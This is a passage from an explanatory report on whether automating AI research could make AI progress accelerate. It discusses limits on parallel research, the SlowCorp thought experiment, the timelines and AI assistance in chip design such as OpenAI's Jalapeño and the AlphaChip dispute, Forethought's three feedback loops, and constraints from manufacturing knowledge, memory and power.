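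Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. This could change if automation makes the number of researchers grow extremely quickly. In his analysis, whether AI progress then accelerates depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard prediction of an explosion holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort, but faster than steady growth requires, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

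An example with invented numbers shows how much the cases differ. Suppose the returns to software research are 2, with no other penalty for working in parallel. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, while only 1.4 times as many are needed to keep growth steady. If the company is already at its ceiling and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, later doublings take:

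| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.7 times | 10.1 months | 8.5 months | 7.1 months |
| 1.4 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

High estimated returns to research are therefore not enough to predict an explosion. In Trammell's model, low returns still rule one out, because a ceiling can only slow progress.

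The factory example is convincing evidence that the pace of progress has a limit, but not that the limit is low. Doubling productivity in ten minutes would be about 100,000 times as fast as Moore's law, and most industries improve far more slowly than chips. AI research could speed up tenfold and still be far below such a limit.

### Waiting for results and for each other

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. One is that experiments have serial depth, so some computations cannot start until others have finished. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but each experiment finishes sooner only if the technology improves, for example through faster chips.

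Serial depth also matters between experiments. A project might need ten tests in a row, each taking two weeks, with researchers spending three weeks after each one interpreting the result and planning what to do next. That project would take 50 weeks. AI researchers who could do all the thinking instantly would finish in 20 weeks, and adding a million more of them would not shorten the project further. They could finish sooner only by running the tests for every possible result in advance. If each test had three possible results, that would take 29,524 tests instead of ten.

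Trying everything at once is even less practical for whole models. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, even if each parameter were a single bit. A device that could store them all using today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

The other reason is the difficulty of coordination. A million researchers have to divide themselves among promising directions without duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. The number of possible pairs of researchers grows much faster than the number of researchers, from about 50 million pairs among 10,000 people to about 500 billion among a million. Someone has to work out which pairs need to talk, even though most don't.

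AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off rise in the ceiling when AI takes over from human researchers. After that, progress would keep accelerating only if the ceiling kept rising.

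In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he also suggested that companies could run larger AI systems instead of more of them. Large projects are hard to divide among people who each understand only a small part. A single AI system four times as big might do the work of four employees without dividing it.

Several other advantages of using AI systems as researchers don't depend on their number. They might improve their judgement about which ideas to pursue much faster than people can. They would also presumably not leave to found a competitor, and some economic models suggest that their staying would speed up technological progress considerably.

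AI systems that do research currently think too much alike. Copies of a model share the same biases, so a million of them may search a narrower range of ideas than a much smaller number of people. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to be able to fix this lack of variety eventually, because they can alter neural networks far more easily than human brains.

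### How to find the ceiling

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The experimenters could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and see whether larger groups became useful.

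Suppose that in one day, 10 agents make training 2 per cent faster, 100 agents make it 6.3 per cent faster and 1,000 agents make it 7 per cent faster. Between 10 and 100 agents, λ is about 0.5. Between 100 and 1,000 it is less than 0.05, so the group has nearly reached its ceiling. If better coordination tools let 1,000 agents make training 20 per cent faster, the original tools caused the ceiling, rather than a lack of improvements to find.

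The fixed period matters because progress can slow either because extra agents can't work usefully at the same time or because the problem has become harder. Existing results don't separate these causes. METR (2026) used the NanoGPT contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value than AI agents. This is useful for deciding whom to employ, but an agent's progress may level off with more spending because the easy improvements have run out. Trammell's experiment avoids this problem by starting every group from the same code.

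The contest's history could also help. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turns it into 19 tasks, each starting from the previous record's training code. If most of the record-breaking changes also worked when added to much older code, a larger group could have found them at the same time. But even a very large group would have had to find them one after another if each depended on the ones before it.

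NanoGPT is probably easier to work on in parallel than research at a leading company, because the model is small, every attempt has a clear score, and the goal is already set. If the speedup from parallel work has a low ceiling even here, that would be evidence against the idea that a million AI researchers could speed up AI progress enormously. Finding a high ceiling would be less informative, because it might not carry over to training runs that take months.

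### Slow, normal and automated companies

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research approaches the question from the opposite direction, by asking how much damage it would do to make researchers slower and fewer. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, describe three imaginary companies. They have the same total amount of computing, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but very different workforces:

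| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | None better than today's median | Similar to a leading AI company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of a year or less to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp slows progress at least tenfold, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by at least a similar factor. His best guess is a speedup of about 20 times.

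The thought experiment is aimed at people who think SlowCorp would get very little done but AutomatedCorp would hardly outperform NormalCorp. They need to explain why returns to research labour would fall sharply just above the level human companies happen to have reached. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can expect automation to achieve little without contradicting themselves.

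Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a parallelisation penalty that gets worse as companies grow. Their numbers imply a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees but only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The first, fivefold increase in staff and the later 50-fold increase therefore each raise the pace just over threefold. Including this penalty makes the comparison fairer, but Greenblatt and Lifland assume that 200,000 researchers are still below Trammell's ceiling and that AI researchers have overcome their lack of diversity.

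Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of R&D rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55, gives a similar answer. A 50-fold gain from speed and a threefold gain from numbers multiply output by about 160, which would raise the pace about 16-fold before counting any gain in quality. The formula and the thought experiment rely on the same person's judgement, so neither independently supports the other.

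### Where the comparison may break down

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why slowing researchers down might do more harm than speeding them up would do good. People need time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so they may achieve much less in a week than a fiftieth of what they would in a year. Giving SlowCorp two weeks easily corrects for this. The best researchers may also matter far more than typical ones. Losing them could be disastrous for SlowCorp, while the thousands more that AutomatedCorp gains might help it much less than the first few did.

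A more general objection is that companies have already balanced their spending between people and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, which needs both land and water. A farm grows very little with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is so delicately balanced, because its compute grew more than 10 million-fold in about 12 years and remained useful. They add that no salary can buy a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast, so companies have never been able to find the best balance.

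That reply is weaker than it looks, because researchers had years to adapt their methods as compute grew, while SlowCorp has only a week. It has 500 million H100s, or 625,000 for each researcher, and nobody today would know how to use that many. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed highly automated ways to run experiments and might do much better. If SlowCorp does poorly mostly because it is unprepared, its results are little evidence of how much it would help to have faster researchers. AutomatedCorp would also need time to adapt, though its researchers could adapt at 50 times human speed.

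Greenblatt and Lifland offer another thought experiment in reply to anyone who might believe, from knowing how AI research works, that today's researchers already use their compute about as well as possible. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could argue in the same way that faster researchers would hardly help them, and the aliens would be wrong if NormalCorp really does far outperform SlowCorp. Without specific evidence that human researchers are near a limit, we have no reason to think our position is different.

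This is a good reason not to assume that returns fall sharply at today's level. But researchers at AutomatedCorp could use the same argument to predict another large gain from becoming 50 times faster still, and so on indefinitely. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that gains must eventually reach a limit, for example once researchers have done all the useful theoretical work and know exactly which experiments to run. They say it is very unclear how far away that limit is, and that varying research labour in real experiments could help to find it.

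If automation sped up AI research more than 20-fold, Greenblatt thinks the world would probably see at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year. He assumes that AI capable of this arrives before 2032 and that the company pushes ahead without outside obstacles. He thinks that even if ideas soon became much harder to find, progress would be unlikely to slow enough to prevent this.

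AutomatedCorp gets most of its advantage from speed, so the time its experiments take limits it more than the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland specify that its training runs get no faster. To researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, a three-month training run would feel like twelve and a half years. They could fill the time with smaller tests and theoretical work. But if each advance depended on the result of the previous three-month run, AutomatedCorp could make only four advances a year, the same as NormalCorp.

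## How quickly better chips can be designed and built

Past chip research produced about five doublings of performance for each doubling of effort, while estimates for software are mostly between one and two. Many people still expect AI to speed up software first. This can be true despite the higher returns in chips, because returns measure how much progress a given effort eventually produces, while delays, such as the wait for a factory to make new chips, determine when that progress arrives.

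To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose AI takes over software and chip research in the same month. Software efficiency improves by a factor of 2 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.25 in the third, as the easy improvements run out. Chip research produces larger gains, but no new chips arrive until the third year, when they make the company's hardware five times as powerful. After two years, software has tripled the company's effective compute and hardware has added nothing. After three years, software has contributed a factor of 3.75 and hardware a factor of 5.

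R&D World reports that a software upgrade also raised the peak AI performance of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, from 40 to 67 trillion operations a second. Nvidia says the computer's successor will double the upgraded version's performance at running AI models, but it won't arrive until the first half of 2027, and customers will have to buy it.

### From design to data centre

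Designers first decide what a chip should do, then describe its circuits in code. Software tools turn the code into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout. Meanwhile, verification engineers simulate the circuits and prove some of their properties mathematically, because mistakes are much more expensive to fix after manufacturing. Sending the finished layout to the factory is called tape-out. A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years to get from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*.

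The factory builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then joins the finished chips to stacks of fast memory. Engineers test the first samples and often send a corrected design back to the factory. Once the chip works, the factory makes it in large numbers, and other companies assemble the chips into racks for data centres.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how long these stages can take even when a project moves fast. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom to run AI models, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that it isn't designed for training them. The dates below come from Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis:

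| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts hiring the design team | Mid-2024 | |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 months |
| First samples reach OpenAI's laboratory | About May 2026 | 6 months |
| Factories complete most of the planned production | End of 2027 | 19 months |

OpenAI (2026) gives a shorter time to tape-out, nine months, because it counts from the initial design and leaves out the time spent building a team. With that time included, the whole sequence takes 41 months. The sequence would still take 25 months if AI did everything before tape-out instantly.

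Companies can start the next chip before the last one is finished, so they don't have to wait 41 months between generations. OpenAI is already well into its second chip and has begun planning a third. But this overlap does not shorten the feedback loop. The AI that helps design the second chip has to run on older hardware, because the first is not yet available in large numbers.

New chip designs also take time to affect the world's total computing power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that factories need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. If every factory switched today to a design twice as powerful, the world would have three times its present computing power after a year, compared with twice as much under the old design. Doubling chip performance would therefore have raised the total by only 50 per cent.

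### Which stages AI labour could shorten

Nobody has measured how much of this work is intellectual. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assumes that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers the returns from about 5 to about 3 if AI increases only the thinking. The share must vary widely between stages. Writing circuit code is almost entirely intellectual, while running a factory also takes machines, materials and people on site.

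AI can already write circuit code quickly, but this speeds up the whole chip project less. Synopsys, a design-software company, reported that AI agents made producing and checking circuit code up to 50 times as fast. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* that such figures from vendors do not measure the time needed to deliver a chip. If producing and checking code takes six months of a 30-month project, the project would still take about 24 months after a 50-fold speedup in that work.

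Verification is harder to speed up because an AI can misunderstand what the designers want. Zihao Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer of data in every clock cycle or a certain average rate during bursts of traffic. An AI might choose the wrong meaning and then write tests based on the same mistake, so the faulty circuit would pass. Engineers may also have to repeat most of their checks after a small change, because editing one line of code for a signal that many parts of the chip use can greatly alter the layout and timing.

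Better verification could still save more time than faster coding. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 per cent of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version, and 75 per cent ran late. The results were self-reported and a vendor sponsored the survey, but it suggests that most projects need more than one round of manufacturing. If each extra round takes as long as Jalapeño's first samples did, an AI that avoids one by catching the fault in simulation would save about six months.

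AI could also get new chips into use sooner by writing their software. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's coding system, Codex, wrote efficient kernels for a type of model that Jalapeño had not run before, without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. At some settings, the chip's output more than doubled in under two weeks. They judge Jalapeño's software more mature than that of Nvidia's Rubin chip, which taped out a month before Jalapeño. However, Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in August 2026, while OpenAI still had only engineering samples of its chip.

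Extra AI labour can do much less to speed up manufacturing. A factory cannot add the tenth layer of a chip before the ninth, however many engineers it employs. To develop smaller transistors, engineers have to make and measure test wafers, just as AI researchers have to train test models. AI might reduce the number of tests by choosing better ones, but each test would still take time in the factory. If a manufacturer's factories are already at capacity, it has to build another one to make more chips, which takes years.

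### AlphaChip and the dispute about it

Google has used AI for part of its chip layout since 2020. Its AlphaChip system learned by trial and reward where to place a chip's large blocks, such as memories. A good arrangement keeps the wires short, which saves power and lets signals arrive sooner. Google has used AlphaChip layouts in successive versions of its AI processor, the TPU. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who developed AlphaChip, report in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that there were 10 in the v5e, which Google sent for manufacture in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in 2021 and 25 in Trillium in 2022. They also report that AlphaChip outperformed Google's human experts by a wider margin each time.

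Other specialists in chip design dispute that the method is better than older ones that need less computing power. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compares it with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes many random changes to a layout and applies a gradually stricter standard for keeping them. When the group first reported that simulated annealing did better, AlphaChip's developers replied that the test was unfair because the critics had not trained the system on other chips first, had used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience for it, had sometimes stopped training too early, and had tested it on older manufacturing technology.

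In a revised version from late 2025, Cheng and colleagues tried to answer these objections. They used the pre-trained model that Google had released, trained it for twice as long as Google recommended, and added tests with modern 7-nanometre technology. They scored the layouts on wire length, density and congestion, with lower scores being better:

| Test design | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing |
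|---|---|---|
| One processor | 0.761 after 55 hours | 0.750 after 11 hours |
| Same design at twice the size | 0.735 after 86 hours | 0.729 after 7 hours |
| Same design at four times the size | 0.707 after 189 hours | 0.693 after 10 hours |

Simulated annealing's score was only 1 or 2 per cent better, but it needed far less computing. Cheng and colleagues also completed the layouts with commercial design software and found that the score is a poor predictor of a finished chip's power use and speed. They conclude that simulated annealing and human experts also do better than AlphaChip on those final measurements.

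In a blind internal study at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, not counting ties. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated the criticisms and in 2024 published an addendum that AlphaChip's developers say upheld their work. Cheng and colleagues reply that neither the data nor the code was fully available as of November 2025, so outsiders cannot reproduce the original results. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning inefficiently and suggests learning from human experts' layouts.

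Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for very expensive products, but it doesn't rule out that a cheaper method could have matched them. The dispute matters less for the speed of chip progress than its bitterness suggests, because placing the blocks is only one of the steps before tape-out. Automating that step also took time. Goldie and colleagues say they worked for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the team's measures.

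### What AI achieved in chip design by 2026

Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its AI system that improved a training kernel, had also removed unnecessary bits from a TPU arithmetic circuit used to multiply matrices. According to Google, TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, but its ordinary design tools independently found the same saving at a later step. The result therefore shows that AI can edit an expertly designed circuit, but not that it made the final chip better.

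OpenAI reports larger gains from using AI to design its Jalapeño chip. According to figures it gave Shan and colleagues, AI assistance made the chip's matrix-multiplication units 10 per cent smaller and another group of arithmetic units 8 per cent smaller. The whole chip shrank by less because it also contains memory and connections. In tests on several open models, Jalapeño produced more output per watt than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip that SemiAnalysis had been able to test. SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests, but OpenAI supplied the numbers, and they do not cover the long, multi-step tasks that agents perform.

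It is unclear how much AI sped up Jalapeño's development. OpenAI says its models accelerated parts of the design. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* notes that the companies have not made clear how extensively they used AI. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very good team.

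Start-ups have automated more of the process, but for simpler chips. In March 2026, Krishna, Krishna and Chin reported in *Design Conductor* that an agent from their company, Verkor, had turned a 219-word description of a processor into a finished layout in 12 hours. They compare the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. Similar designs are freely available online, so the agent's training data may have helped it. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* described an improved version that designed a chip specialised for running AI models in 80 hours.

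One person can now do chip design work that used to require a team. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a developer who worked evenings and weekends with a group of AI agents and took a small neural-network chip from nothing to tape-out in five weeks. The design went onto a shared manufacturing run, in which many small customers split the cost of a wafer.

Another start-up, Architect Labs, says its AI took less than two weeks to design and verify Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and drones, from a specification by two human architects. According to company figures published by the Chinese news site iFeng, Redwood would deliver 3.4 times as much performance per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano if Samsung made it with the Jetson's 8-nanometre technology. Architect Labs calculated this from tests on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure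 after manufacture. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie therefore calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Nvidia may already be selling the Jetson's successor by the time a factory could make Redwood.

In November, Architect Labs announced Frostbite, a processor whose basic architecture was designed by AI agents. In the company's simulations, it was 4.59 times as efficient as a simple conventional core across 25 test programs. The agents had used ten of those programs to tune the design. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient than* (2026) reports that Frostbite was 3.83 times as efficient on the other 15. It can't run existing software, and nobody has manufactured it. The agents' first specification ran to 141 pages, but the team deleted it because many of its numbers were physically impossible.

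These projects suggest that AI could soon make small, specialised chips much cheaper to design. They are weaker evidence about the largest AI processors, which have to work with advanced memory, thousands of other chips and a lot of existing software. Even if AI cut design time from two years to two weeks, chips would still have to wait for factory capacity.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought divide the ways AI could improve its own hardware and software into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training. In the chip technology loop, AI makes each chip better by taking over the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by building and running the factories and even mining the raw materials.

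They estimate the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI had fully automated each loop:

| Loop | Main delays | Chance on its own | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50 per cent | |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make the chips | 65 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |

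The feedback loops most likely to make progress accelerate also have the longest delays. Forethought gives chip technology a better chance than software because its measured returns to research are high. It expects these returns to fall as chips approach physical limits, but to stay above one. It gives chip production the best chance because robots could build more robots. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, which is enough for steady growth, and any improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could slow this growth, though in the past new technology has more than made up for such shortages.

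Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The numbers leave out regulation, wars and other human obstacles. They also apply only after full automation, so the 80 per cent, for example, does not cover whether robots will ever be able to build a chip factory. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be about 83 per cent. Forethought's combined estimate is lower partly because a single problem, such as extra intelligence being of little use in research, would weaken both.

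Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in the order shown, with software first partly because its delays are short. Chip research takes place mostly outside AI companies, which makes it harder for those companies to collect training data, and its tasks are more varied. Hardware researchers also have to test ideas in the physical world, so an AI gets slower feedback on its work. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

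In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software first improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then more slowly. Later, better chips and more factories start a second acceleration, which is slow at first. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better with the present approach, and about a million times better before reaching a known physical limit on energy efficiency.

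### Knowledge that is hard to write down

AI might be unable to take over chip manufacturing quickly because much of the necessary knowledge is not written down. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that manufacturing knowledge at firms such as TSMC is tacit and spread across some 90,000 people. Dan Wang, in *How Technology Grows*, calls this process knowledge and compares it to cooking. Someone with a well-equipped kitchen and a very detailed recipe may still cook badly without experience. Similarly, a technician might recognise from long practice that a machine is about to drift out of adjustment but be unable to explain how they know.

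Forethought accepts part of this objection. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip technology after software, partly because hardware researchers pass on specialised knowledge "from master to apprentice". This leaves AI developers with few records of that knowledge to train models on.

The objection is strongest against the claim that an AI company could soon build a rival to TSMC. It is weaker if TSMC uses AI itself, because its staff can supply the missing experience while AI analyses measurements and suggests tests. It hardly applies to chip design, since Nvidia and OpenAI already design chips without knowing everything TSMC knows about making them. AI could improve designs while people still ran the factories, but what those factories could make would limit the gains.

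But manufacturers could perhaps afford to build much faster if AI made chips extremely valuable. Shulman calculated that a chip could earn back its price within days by running AI that does the work of a first-rate engineer. If so, customers would pay far more for chips than they do now. The business school IMD describes how a large order sped up construction in the past. To win Apple's business, TSMC spent $9 billion on a new production line and finished it in a record 11 months, with 6,000 people working around the clock.

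The Apple case shows that money can shorten construction, but even with a great deal of it, construction took 11 months. In that time, an AI company could train three new models in a row. TSMC also already had experienced people to do the work. To build ten such lines at once, it would need ten times as many of them, as well as more machines from suppliers such as ASML, which would also need more experienced people and equipment.

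Even when demand is high, the manufacturer also has to be willing to risk building new capacity. In *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026), the analyst Ben Thompson argues that TSMC's caution about doing so limits the supply of AI chips. According to a reader's summary, he considers this caution rational for TSMC, but thinks it already costs the big cloud companies billions of dollars in lost revenue and will cost them far more by 2028. TSMC would be left with idle factories if demand fell. Customers could take on some of this risk by paying in advance, and would have more reason to if AI labour became as profitable as Shulman expects.

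### Packaging, memory and power

More processor factories alone would not be enough. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026, lists shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on data-centre growth, along with delays in connecting to the electricity grid. All of these affect a processor like Jalapeño. Its designers chose the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia and AMD also want for their latest chips. A company can't sell a better processor without enough memory for it.

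Electricity is already the main limit for some AI companies. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI has the money and floor space for more chips but not the power to run them. A data centre's electricity supply depends on its grid connection, cooling and backup equipment. Companies often wait longer for a grid connection than for chips or buildings, so some install gas turbines on site. xAI relies heavily on them at its Colossus 2 data centre, where the grid connection is far behind schedule.

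Better chips can ease this shortage because they do more with the same electricity. Based on Nvidia's results, SemiAnalysis estimates that the new Vera Rubin systems produce 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the earlier GB200 systems. A company with a fixed power supply could replace its GB200s with these systems and run several times as many AI researchers. If AI helped to design more efficient chips, the company could upgrade again, but each time it would have to wait for factories to make the new chips.
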